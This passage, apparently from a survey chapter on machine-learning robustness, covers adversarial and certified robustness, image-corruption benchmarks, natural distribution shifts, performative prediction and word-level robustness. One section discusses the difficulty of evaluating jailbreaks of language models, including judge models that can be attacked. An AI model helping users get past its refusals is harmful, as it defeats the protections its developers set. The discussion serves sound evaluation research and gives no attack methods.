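These radii are small. A radius of 0.5 lets an attacker change 1,000 values by about four steps each, out of 255, but a standard-size ImageNet picture has about 150,000 values. RobustBench's ImageNet test lets the attacker change all of them by four steps, an L2 distance of about 6.

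Certifying one image took 110 seconds, while a plain prediction from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds. The number of copies needed rises quickly with the radius, and a radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 even if every copy receives the same label. A certificate can also be wrong because the random sample was unlucky, though the chance of this was set at only 0.1 per cent in these tests. The certificate covers only the vote over noisy copies, so a developer who deploys the original classifier without the noise gets no guarantee.

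### Where image classifiers stand

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked why CIFAR-10 was still unsolved after a decade. The best accuracy under AutoAttack was then about 71 per cent, while ordinary accuracy was close to 100. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images and fitted a formula to the results. For perfect training data it is

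*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training images and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the model and the data grow, but *E* remains. They used the results to choose a better balance between model size and data, and reached 73.71 per cent with a model trained on 500 million samples, most of them artificial.

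The formula also predicts that accuracy will level off near 90 per cent. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. This forecast extrapolates far beyond the best measured result and applies to one family of networks and one style of training. A better training method could change it.

Bartoldson and colleagues then examined the 2,629 altered images that their best model got wrong. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to label them, and the researchers judged 727 invalid because they no longer clearly showed their original subject. In 39 per cent of these, the attack had made the image look like an object of another class, and most of the human labellers made the same mistake as the model. Without the invalid images, the model's score rises to 79.49 per cent.

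They put average human accuracy on the whole test at 90.46 per cent, very close to the predicted ceiling. I think this match is weak evidence, because it comes from only three people and assumes that they would have correctly labelled all 7,371 images that the model got right. The invalid images are more important, because the test assumes that a change of eight steps never alters what a picture shows, and that seems to be false for about 7 per cent of the test set.

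More recent progress on this ranking has been slow. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 186 models from RobustBench. The most robust CIFAR-10 model scores 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack. On unaltered images it scores 93.6 per cent, about six points below the best ordinary classifier. The newest CIFAR-10 models in the collection date from 2024, so progress may have stalled or researchers may have moved on to other problems. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the models average only 32 per cent.

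### Do real attackers need tiny changes?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, doubted that research on small input changes had much to do with security. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers don't mind. A spammer can design an image from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

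Gilmer and colleagues also objected that a limit on distance poorly reflects what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, but it changes most of the pixel values and usually counts as a large change. Two altered pictures can also be the same L2 distance from the original even though one looks almost the same as the original and the other looks badly damaged.

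Researchers usually defend the study of small changes as a minimal test case. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe resistance to them as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. An attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones, so a model that fails against small changes will also fail when larger ones are allowed. A fixed limit on the size of the change also lets researchers compare methods. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds that researchers may want to measure how machine learning behaves in the worst case even when there is no attacker.

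The reply is a good defence of the research, and Gilmer and colleagues had explicitly exempted work with such aims from their criticism. But it doesn't support the claim that a better score makes a product safer. A classifier that improves from 71 to 75 per cent on CIFAR-10 may be no better at handling a covered sign. The word "necessary" also needs qualifying, because a model shouldn't be required to keep the old label on one of the invalid images.

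### Language models and the loss of a fixed test

Research on language models mostly no longer requires changes to the input to be small. Users can sometimes get a model to produce material that its developers trained it to refuse, and researchers who study this usually set no limit on what the user may type. This is closer to what Gilmer and colleagues wanted, but Rando and colleagues argue that it has also made the problems "harder to define, solve and evaluate".

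Robustness is harder to test in a language model than in an image classifier, where the tester knows the right label and the allowed changes. The tester of a language model has to decide whether text is harmful, which depends on context and judgement. Researchers often leave this decision to another language model, which may count a harmless answer as a successful attack or may itself be open to attack. The tester must also check that the model is still useful, since a model can be safe simply because it refuses every request. Companies often update their models without notice, so other researchers can't repeat the test on the same system. According to Rando and colleagues, people still found stronger attacks than automated searches did, so the field lacks a good equivalent of AutoAttack.

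Some researchers think robustness may be easier to achieve in one respect for language models than for image classifiers. A classifier must answer "cat" for some pictures and not for others, whereas a language model should never give instructions for making explosives, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, which makes such a prohibition hard to define and to test. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but say that worst-case security has barely improved.

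They recommend that researchers state whether they are demonstrating a danger in a real system or trying to understand the problem scientifically. For scientific work they favour narrow, formal problems, and mention limits on how far an attacker may modify a sentence as one possibility. Such a limit would make results comparable again, but it would be as artificial as the limit of eight brightness steps, and the objection about real attackers would also apply to it.

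## Robustness to noise, blur and other image corruptions

Fog, camera shake and file compression also make image classifiers fail, although nobody chooses them for that purpose. Researchers call this kind of accidental damage to an image a corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, defined a classifier's corruption robustness as its average accuracy over a chosen list of corruptions:

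average over *c* in *C* of [ share of images for which *f*(*c*(*x*)) = *y* ]

*C* is the list of corruptions, and *c*(*x*) is the image *x* after corruption *c*. Unlike robust accuracy, this is an average-case measure, so one corruption that makes the classifier fail lowers the score without reducing it to zero. The average is supposed to reflect how often each corruption occurs in the world.

### ImageNet-C and its reference model

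Hendrycks and Dietterich turned this definition into a test called ImageNet-C. They used a program to apply 15 types of corruption to the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects, such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each type has five levels of severity, which makes 75 damaged versions of every photograph. Developers are not supposed to train on these corruptions, so the test includes four extra types for tuning a model beforehand.

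Some corruptions are much harder than others. To adjust for this, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's error rates at the five severities for each one and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The mean corruption error is the average of the 15 ratios, written as a percentage. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower scores are better.

The choice of AlexNet can decide which of two models looks better. ResNet-50, a widely used later network, has a corruption error of 80 for Gaussian noise and 57 for brightness, which correspond to error rates of about 70.9 and 32.2 per cent. Compare it on these two corruptions with an invented model that handles noise better and brightness worse:

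| Model | Noise error | Brightness error | Average error | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 88.6% | 56.5% | 72.6% | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 70.9% | 32.2% | 51.5% | 68.5 |
| Invented model | 60.0% | 42.0% | 51.0% | 71.0 |

The invented model makes fewer errors on average but gets the worse score. One point of brightness error raises the score about 1.6 times as much as one point of noise error because AlexNet made fewer errors on brightness. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline would work, even one that is always wrong. With that baseline, the score would equal the average error, so the invented model would get the better score.

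A model can also improve its score just by becoming more accurate on all images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore calculate a relative version, which subtracts each model's error on unaltered images first. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, that error fell from 43.5 to 23.9 per cent and the mean corruption error fell from 100 to 76.7, but the relative score rose to 105. ResNet-50 lost slightly more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet did. Some larger networks did improve on both measures, and ResNeXt-101 scored 62.2 and 80.1. (Effective robustness, a later measure, makes a similar correction for natural shifts in the data.)

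When Hendrycks and Dietterich cleaned the images with a noise-removal program before classifying them, ResNet-50's error score rose from 76.7 to 82.1. The program probably wiped out fine detail in images that had damage other than noise.

They also built a companion test, ImageNet-P, which measures whether a model's answer stays the same rather than whether it is correct. It consists of short sequences in which a picture changes very slightly from frame to frame. In sequences that gradually changed the picture's scale, ResNet-18 changed its answer between consecutive frames 15.6 per cent of the time.

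### What a review of the field found

Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) reviewed earlier research on the problem in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*. They searched Compendex, an engineering database, for work from January 2012 to July 2021. One search combined terms for robustness, computer vision and deep learning. Another left out the vision terms, because many relevant papers don't mention vision in their titles or abstracts, and covered only leading conferences. They screened titles and abstracts, read the remaining papers in full, and kept 53 that proposed or tested something against non-deliberate damage. Nearly half of the excluded papers were solely about attacks, although the search terms did not mention attacks.

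Most of the 53 papers did not formally define robustness. Research on attacks defines it precisely by limiting how much an image can change, but such limits rarely suit natural damage. Salt-and-pepper noise, for example, turns scattered pixels fully black or white, so a single affected pixel will usually exceed a limit of eight brightness steps. Most of the papers assumed that performance should not fall when images are altered, without specifying which alterations count, how severe they may be or how likely they are.

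Drenkow and colleagues report that accuracy on corrupted images was often as much as 30 to 40 percentage points below accuracy on clean ones. Noise was the most harmful type of corruption in 20 of the 31 studies that compared several types. In 11 studies, models still lost more than 20 points to noise after the researchers applied their own remedy. Some of the tests were also too easy. Of the 18 studies that included corrupted images in training, 10 appeared to use matching corruptions in the test. Several studies found that such training helps with the corruptions it includes but not with others.

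The review criticises the mean corruption error for giving every corruption the same weight, although some are far more common or more dangerous than others, and calls the choice of AlexNet as the reference "essentially arbitrary". The example above supports the complaint about AlexNet. The equal weighting is at least as serious a problem, because the average should reflect how often each corruption occurs, and with equal weights it does not.

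### Snow in Florida

Drenkow and colleagues supply the missing definition by describing how an image is produced. A sensor records things of interest, such as street signs, in an environment with its own weather, lighting and obstacles, and software may then compress or alter the picture. They define a corrupted image as one from the same distribution in which the environment, the sensor or the software takes a rare value, meaning one with a probability below some small threshold. In a distribution shift, the probabilities themselves change. A tester measures corruption robustness by making the rare value common, such as by adding snow to every picture, while keeping the same mix of signs.

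Suppose a car reads street signs in Florida, where one picture in 10,000 shows snow, and its accuracy is 40 points lower in snow. This weakness lowers its overall accuracy by only 0.004 of a point, and a snowy picture counts as a corruption. If the manufacturer then sells the car in Norway, the signs, language and landscape are different, which is a distribution shift. If a quarter of the pictures there show snow, the same weakness lowers overall accuracy by 10 points, and snowy pictures are no longer rare. In Egypt, the signs would also be different, but snow would still count as a corruption.

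Whether a change counts as a shift therefore depends on which distribution the developer starts from. If the developer had planned for Florida and Norway together, the move would not be a shift. If the developer had assumed that snow never falls in Florida, a test with snow would be a shift even there, as Drenkow and colleagues accept. They also give no value for the threshold. The distinction is still useful because it shows whether the old accuracy figure remains valid, as in Florida, or has to be measured again, as in Norway. But applying it requires knowing how common each condition is, and the review found that studies linked their corruptions only loosely, if at all, to how often they occur in reality.

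### Test conditions in the training data

A test of rare conditions works best when those conditions hardly appear in the model's training data. This was largely true of ImageNet-C when most models were trained on ImageNet's curated photographs. Many newer models are trained on hundreds of millions of images from the web, such as those in the LAION collections. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found noisy, blurred and compressed images. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean that a model handles unfamiliar corruptions well, or only that it was trained on similar images.

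Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, separated these explanations for a related case, artistic style. CLIP, a model that learns from pictures and their captions, recognises objects in sketches and paintings unusually well. It still did well after earlier work removed near-copies of the test pictures from its training data, but at least 6.4 per cent of the remaining training pictures were themselves sketches, paintings or similar. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP on 57 million pictures selected to be natural photographs only, it did noticeably worse on the artistic ones. Removing near-copies of the test pictures is therefore not enough to test whether a model can handle an unfamiliar style if thousands of pictures in similar styles remain in its training data.

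Models trained on photographs may cope better with noise partly because some of their training photographs are already noisy. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) compared such models with models trained on computer-generated pictures, which lack the usual camera noise. SynCLR, trained on generated pictures, classified 80.5 per cent of clean images correctly, but only 43.2 per cent of images with shot noise, the graininess seen in photographs taken in poor light. MoCo v3, trained on photographs, was less accurate on clean images, at 76.7 per cent, but reached 57.1 per cent on the noisy ones. The two models differ in other ways, so the training pictures may not explain the whole gap. If they explain much of it, models trained on ImageNet had already seen something like ImageNet-C's noise during training.

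Making the old corruptions stronger doesn't solve the problem. *SwordBench* (2026) found that only two of 19 corruptions, Gaussian and shot noise, consistently reduced accuracy across versions of CLIP. It left out the highest severity because the corruption often hid the object. Researchers still use ImageNet-C, and *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) includes it among the benchmarks for methods that adjust a model while it is in use.

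### LAION-C

Li and colleagues responded by designing six distortions strange enough to be rare even on the web. They applied each at five strengths to 273 photographs from each of 16 broad classes, such as dogs, boats and chairs, producing 131,040 test images. They tested 58 vision models, and also tested the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a sample of the images.

For comparison, 19 students each classified 600 distorted images in a darkened booth, making 11,400 trials. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Guessing would give about 6 per cent. The accuracies, averaged over the five strengths, were:

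| Distortion | What it does | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | rebuilds the picture from small photographs of matching colour | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Glitched | displaces strips of the picture and its colours | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Vertical lines | redraws the picture as short, bent strokes | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Geometric shapes | covers it with circles, squares and stars | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
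| Stickers | covers it with scraps of other photographs | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| Luminance checkerboard | brightens and darkens alternate squares | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |

The best model, a large network called EVA, scored 67.5 per cent across all six distortions. The best human score was 55.2 per cent, and the human average was 47.0. GPT-4o scored 54.1 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2. A version of ResNet-50 that scores 81.2 per cent on ordinary ImageNet scored 19.9 per cent on the distorted images.

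Each student saw only two of the distortions, so the figure of 55.2 combines the top scores of different people. This favors humans, but the best model still scores clearly higher. Its lead comes almost entirely from the shapes, the stickers and the checkerboard, while people score slightly higher on mosaics and glitches.

The stickers hide between 66 and 92 per cent of the object on average, and Li and colleagues suspect that models identify it from the visible background, which may be how they outperform people. A model that recognises boats by the sea around them would do well on this test but might fail on a boat in a car park. Models and people also tended to make different mistakes. Their agreement stayed below about 0.45, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 means errors on exactly the same images.

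Low scores could mean that the distortions had destroyed the picture. To check this, Li and colleagues trained one of the models further on ImageNet photographs with the same six distortions. Its average accuracy rose from 57 to 88 per cent, so most of the images still held enough information to be classified. The experiment also shows how badly a score can mislead when a model has trained on the test distortions, since the gain is no evidence that the model would cope better with a seventh. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on LAION-C, but its images are public, and it could become less useful as a test in the same way as ImageNet-C.

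### Do artificial distortions measure anything met in use?

Li and colleagues argue that web data probably already contain every realistic corruption, so a test of unfamiliar conditions has to be artificial. They use LAION-C to represent conditions that nobody can list in advance. They also chose distortions that test generally useful abilities, such as recognising a partly hidden object or adapting to uneven light. This is a good argument for the shapes and the checkerboard, since parked vans often hide objects on real streets and patchy shade often makes the light uneven. It is weaker for the mosaic of tiny photographs, because no car camera will ever record a street that way. Li and colleagues did not compare LAION-C scores with errors in actual use, so the link between them remains an assumption.

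In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene. They compared the models' scores under ImageNet-C's 15 artificial corruptions with their scores on real photographs taken at night and in rain, snow and fog. The overall correlation was 0.759, where 1 would be a perfect match. Artificial snow predicted performance in real snow well (0.867), but artificial fog predicted performance in real fog poorly (0.349), and artificial frost predicted it better (0.680). Changes in brightness were a poor predictor of performance at night (0.270).

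A carmaker who wants to know whether a model works in fog still needs photographs of fog. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers need not go out and photograph bad conditions, but a correlation of 0.759 does not justify that conclusion. It leaves about 42 per cent of the variation between models unexplained. It also concerns only which models do better than others, so it cannot establish how well any of them will do.

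## Robustness when real-world data differ from training data

A photograph taken in real fog may differ from a model's training images in many ways that nobody specified, such as the season, the camera and the traffic on the road. Researchers call such a difference a natural distribution shift when the test data are unmodified, rather than corrupted copies of existing images. Under the general definition, the target is usually accuracy and the modifier is the source of the data.

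### Three ways for data to change

Researchers sort shifts by which part of the data changes:

- In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and answer stays the same. A hospital may start to treat older patients, for example, while any given X-ray is as likely as before to mean pneumonia. The distorted pictures of Li and colleagues also belong here, because a dog covered in stickers is still a dog.
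- In a label shift, the answers change in frequency but each class looks the same as before. During a winter outbreak, the share of patients with pneumonia may rise from 8 to 40 per cent while the disease looks no different on an X-ray.
- In a concept shift, the relation between input and answer changes. Loss of smell was a clear sign of COVID-19 in 2020 but a weaker one by the end of 2022, because the virus had mutated.

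Freiesleben and Grote use the COVID-19 case to illustrate label shift, but a label shift would not change the typical symptoms. The difference between label shift and concept shift affects what a developer can do. After a concept shift, the same symptoms call for a different answer, so a program that sees only the symptoms has to be retrained, because no fixed version can be right in both years.

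A label shift, such as a rise in the share of patients who have pneumonia, can lower a program's overall accuracy while making its alarms more reliable. Suppose a program detects 70 per cent of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy patients. When 8 per cent of patients have pneumonia, the program is right for 930 of every 1,000 patients, and 55 per cent of its alarms are correct. If an outbreak raises the share with pneumonia to 40 per cent, the program is right for only 850 of every 1,000, but 90 per cent of its alarms are correct.

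### Shifts that the model causes

Sometimes the model itself changes the data. If a bank's model rates a borrower as risky, the bank charges more interest, and the higher payments make default likelier. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. They write D(θ) for the distribution that results when people act on a model with parameters θ, and define the model's performative risk as

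PR(θ) = average over *z* in D(θ) of *L*(θ, *z*)

where *z* is a case with its outcome and *L* is the loss. Changing θ changes both the predictions and the cases, which ordinary training doesn't allow for.

Suppose 12 per cent of a group of borrowers default at the normal interest rate, and every percentage point of predicted risk adds 0.4 of a point to the actual default rate. A model trained on data from loans at the normal rate predicts 12 per cent, but once the bank uses it, 16.8 per cent default. The bank retrains the model to predict 16.8 per cent, and 18.7 per cent default. With further retraining, both figures settle at 20 per cent, where the prediction matches the outcome and retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. If every predicted point added 1.2 points instead, each retraining would raise the default rate by more than the last,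 until it reached 100 per cent.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if a small change in the model has a limited effect on the data and the loss function is smooth and sufficiently curved. Under similar conditions, a stable model is also close to the best one, but in general it need not be. In the example, the stable model has an average squared error of 0.16. If the bank always predicted zero risk, only 12 per cent would default and the error would be 0.12. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proved that the only stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model.

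There may also be no stable model. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) mentions traffic predictions, which can defeat themselves. If an app labels a road "clear", drivers may fill it, and if it labels the road "jammed", they may avoid it and leave it clear. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that a stable model may not exist whenever people act on a yes-or-no threshold, and that finding one can be computationally hard even where one must exist. A tester with only data from before the model's release can't observe any of these shifts.

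### New test sets for old models

A shift can occur even when researchers try very carefully to avoid one. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures. For ImageNet, they took pictures from the same website and a similar period and hired workers to check the labels using the original instructions. Every model did worse on the new pictures. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent, and AlexNet's fell from 56.5 to 44.0 per cent.

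One suspect was overfitting to the test set, since researchers had tuned their models against the same pictures for almost ten years. In that case, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had gone through the most tuning. They actually lost slightly less, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. A straight line describes the ImageNet results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

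Each point of accuracy gained on the old ImageNet test set brought slightly more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues suggest that the new pictures were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate pictures, the models almost exactly regained their original scores. But people do about equally well on both test sets, so the difficulty seems to be specific to the models.

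### Separating robustness from accuracy

Suppose model A falls from 80 per cent on standard data to 75 on shifted data, and model B falls from 90 to 76. Model B is more accurate on the shifted data, but it lost 14 points where model A lost 5. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use this example to argue that a measure of robustness should take standard accuracy into account. They define effective robustness as

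ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*))

where acc₁ is the model's standard accuracy, acc₂ is its accuracy on shifted data, and β gives the shifted accuracy that one would expect from an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. With the line from Recht and colleagues as β, one would expect 68.6 per cent from model A and 79.7 from model B. Their effective robustness is then +6.4 and −3.7 points.

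A training method can raise effective robustness and still lower a model's accuracy on shifted data, if standard accuracy falls far enough. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data with the method minus accuracy on the same data without it. They consider a method useful only if both measures are positive.

They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 standard ones, which they used to fit β, and 86 whose developers had tried to make them robust. The natural shifts included the rebuilt ImageNet test, photographs of objects in unusual settings, and frames from videos. Most methods for improving robustness gave little or no benefit on these shifts. Models trained against adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one test of consistency between neighbouring video frames. But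 for one common type of network, their relative robustness on that test averaged −8.5 points, so ordinary training would have given better results.

Robustness to artificial changes poorly predicted effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test, with a correlation of 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. Agnihotri and colleagues found a much higher correlation between scores in artificial and real bad weather, but they did not subtract what standard accuracy predicts. Models that are better at everything will do well on both tests, which may explain part of the difference. The type of shift also matters. On a test of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, combining two methods that alter the training images produced an effective robustness of 11.2 points.

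Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, and the gains were small and uneven. A model trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5 points of effective robustness. Of two models trained on the same 300 million Google pictures, one gained 1.1 points and the other lost 0.23 points. Taori and colleagues also trained models on subsets of ImageNet with fewer pictures per class or fewer classes. This changed the models' accuracy but not their effective robustness, which suggests that more data of the same kind isn't enough.

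### When standard accuracy predicts shifted accuracy

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models to test how widely the straight-line pattern holds. They found it on rebuilt test sets, on satellite images from later years and, less exactly, on wildlife photographs from new cameras. On one rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, the line explained 99.7 per cent of the variation between models. Neural networks and much older methods fell on the same line. More training data of the same kind, longer training and different settings moved a model along the line but not off it.

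They offer a partial explanation based on a simple artificial case. Two classes of input form round clouds in a space with very many dimensions, and a linear classifier separates them. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and also displaces them in a random direction. With so many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the one the classifier uses, so the displacement hardly matters. This leaves

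Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(standard accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into standard deviations. If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 97.7 per cent standard accuracy goes from 2 standard deviations to 1.4, which is 91.9 per cent. A model with 84.1 per cent goes from 1 to 0.7, or 75.8 per cent.

The explanation also predicts that the line will no longer fit if an attacker chooses the direction of the shift after studying the models, or if the shift changes the shape of the clouds. Miller and colleagues tested the effect of shape by adding noise to CIFAR-10 pictures. The line explained only 44 per cent of the variation with ordinary random noise, but 93 per cent with noise that had the same statistical shape as the pictures.

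In the most worrying exception, models that detected tumours in tissue samples with 95 per cent accuracy scored anywhere from 50 to 95 per cent on samples from a new hospital. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the standard score was almost useless for predicting accuracy at the new hospital. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that higher standard accuracy can even go with lower accuracy after the shift. Wrong labels in the training data and many features irrelevant to the task can together be enough to cause this.

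A developer therefore has to check whether the line holds for a particular shift, which normally requires labelled data from the new source. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that where accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of neural networks agree with each other tends to follow one too. Developers can measure agreement without labels, so they can use it for this check when they have only unlabelled data.

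### Models with different training data

Effective robustness compares a model with a chosen group of models, so the result depends on which group is chosen. If researchers fitted β to a more robust group, the expected accuracy would rise and every model's effective robustness would fall, although no model had changed.

Effective robustness is harder to interpret when the models being compared were trained on different data. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned pictures. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the standard test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the standard test was drawn from YFCC. A model scores lower on a standard test that doesn't match its training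 data, so its predicted accuracy on shifted data is also low, and its actual accuracy easily exceeds that prediction.

Shi and colleagues corrected for this by predicting accuracy on shifted data from both standard tests at once. Average effective robustness fell from 5.96 points to zero for CLIP models trained on LAION images, and from 2.59 to 0.77 for those trained on YFCC. Their method requires knowing what every model was trained on, which companies often keep secret.

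Results from 2026 are mixed on how well large pretrained models cope with natural shifts. *nnFoundation* (2026) introduces a model for three-dimensional medical scans, pretrained on a large and varied collection. Its developers adapted this and other models to one dataset and tested them on another with different hospitals, scanners and patients, and nnFoundation had the best overall results. By contrast, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark called EarthShift, the performance of eight models pretrained on satellite data fell by roughly 15 to 20 per cent on new regions, sensors and periods. These models were no more robust than models pretrained on ordinary photographs.

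*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested models for data in tables, such as credit records. Performance fell under every pretraining strategy, but how much depended heavily on the task. It fell most for predicting lead exposure in children from a different socioeconomic group and least for predicting voting in a different region. Pretraining seems to help when its data cover the new conditions. That would fit the success with medical scans, but these studies differ in too many ways to establish it.

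For language models, it is even harder to say what has shifted. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a benchmark for them as a distribution over prompts, formats, scoring rules and judges. A new scoring rule can therefore count as a shift even if every question stays the same.

### Failures hidden in an average

Suppose a program answers 98 per cent of cases correctly in a group that makes up 95 per cent of the data, and 40 per cent correctly in the remaining 5 per cent. Its average accuracy is 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 40 = 95.1 per cent, and a reader who sees only that figure cannot tell that the program gets most cases in the smaller group wrong. If that group grows to half of all cases, the average falls to 69 per cent.

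Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate. It is also the lowest average accuracy that any new mixture of the same groups could produce, since an average can't be lower than its smallest part. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men. The network was 94.8 per cent accurate on average but 41.1 per cent accurate on its worst group.

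Sagawa and colleagues then trained the network to minimise the loss of the group with the highest loss. At first this made no difference, because the network had already memorised almost every training picture, including those of the rare group. When they also stopped training early, before the network could memorise the pictures, worst-group accuracy rose to 88.3 per cent and average accuracy fell to 91.8 per cent.

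The measure covers only the groups someone has defined. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed which species made up the minority group in a test with birds. The performance of one method that had done well on the original groups then fell by about 34.7 per cent.

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected ten datasets with shifts from real applications. Some test a model on sources missing from its training data, such as a new hospital. Others test it on groups that the training data include, sometimes in small numbers. For standard training, the results included:

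| Task | Comparison score | Score under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue from a new hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Toxic comments, average against worst demographic group | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Wheat heads in fields on another continent | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Land use in satellite images, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Code completion in new projects | 75.4% | 67.9% |

The size of a drop in a model's score can be misleading, because the new data may be harder. For example, wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads difficult to tell apart. Koh and colleagues therefore tested two models on the same new fields. The model whose training data included similar fields scored 63.3 per cent, and the model trained without them scored 49.6 per cent, so dense planting can't explain the gap between the two.

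Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops in performance for WILDS and left out others where they found no appreciable loss, including one on recognising objects seen from cars in different places. WILDS therefore shows that natural shifts can greatly reduce performance, but not how often they do. Three training methods designed for such shifts rarely beat standard training. On the tumour task they scored between 59.5 and 68.4 per cent, while standard training scored 70.3. The main exception was the toxic comment task, where the best method raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0 to 70.0 per cent.

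### Choosing a measure

These measures answer different practical questions:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Which program should a hospital buy for its new scanner? | Accuracy on images from that scanner |
| Does the accuracy figure from the old scanner still hold? | Size of the drop |
| Did a training method add robustness beyond a gain in standard accuracy? | Effective robustness |
| Does the program fail a particular kind of patient? | Worst-group accuracy |

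A hospital that bought the program with the smallest drop in accuracy would choose model A, which fell from 80 to 75 per cent, over model B, which fell from 90 to 76. It would get one more wrong answer per 100 patients. Model A would also score better on effective robustness, which can mislead a buyer just as much. A CLIP model with zero effective robustness may still be the most accurate model available for sketches.

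## Robustness to changes of wording in language models

Language models, unlike programs that read X-rays, have to handle differences in wording, since two doctors can describe the same patient in different words. Researchers first tested for this with the definition used for images, in which no sufficiently small change to the input may alter the answer. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, argue that this definition fits text badly. A pixel can be made 3 per cent brighter, but "good" cannot be changed into "nice" by small steps.

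### Words as points in space

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Words that occur in similar surroundings usually get similar numbers. Researchers can therefore measure the distance between two texts much as they do between two images, and set a limit ε. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska call a model *f* continuously robust on a text *x* if

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every point *x*′ within distance ε of *x*

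Discrete robustness requires this only for points that correspond to actual words.

Suppose that embeddings have just two numbers, and that "good" is at (2.0, 1.0), "nice" at (2.2, 1.1) and "bad" at (1.9, 1.2). "Nice" and "bad" are both about 0.22 from "good". If ε is 0.25, a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative must give both "the movie was nice" and "the movie was bad" the same label as "the movie was good", which is right for "nice" but wrong for "bad". Real embeddings often place opposites close together like this, because words such as "good" and "bad" fit into the same sentences.

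Continuous robustness also covers points where there is no word, such as (2.1, 0.9), and almost all the points near a word are like this. If the program gives the wrong label at one of them, it fails the test, even though nobody could type that input. Continuous robustness therefore implies discrete robustness, but not the other way round.

A smaller ε would exclude "bad", but in this example it would exclude "nice" too. Both definitions also allow little more than swapping or deleting single words. A program could pass either test on "the movie was good" and still misclassify "an enjoyable thriller".

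### Rules of language instead of distances

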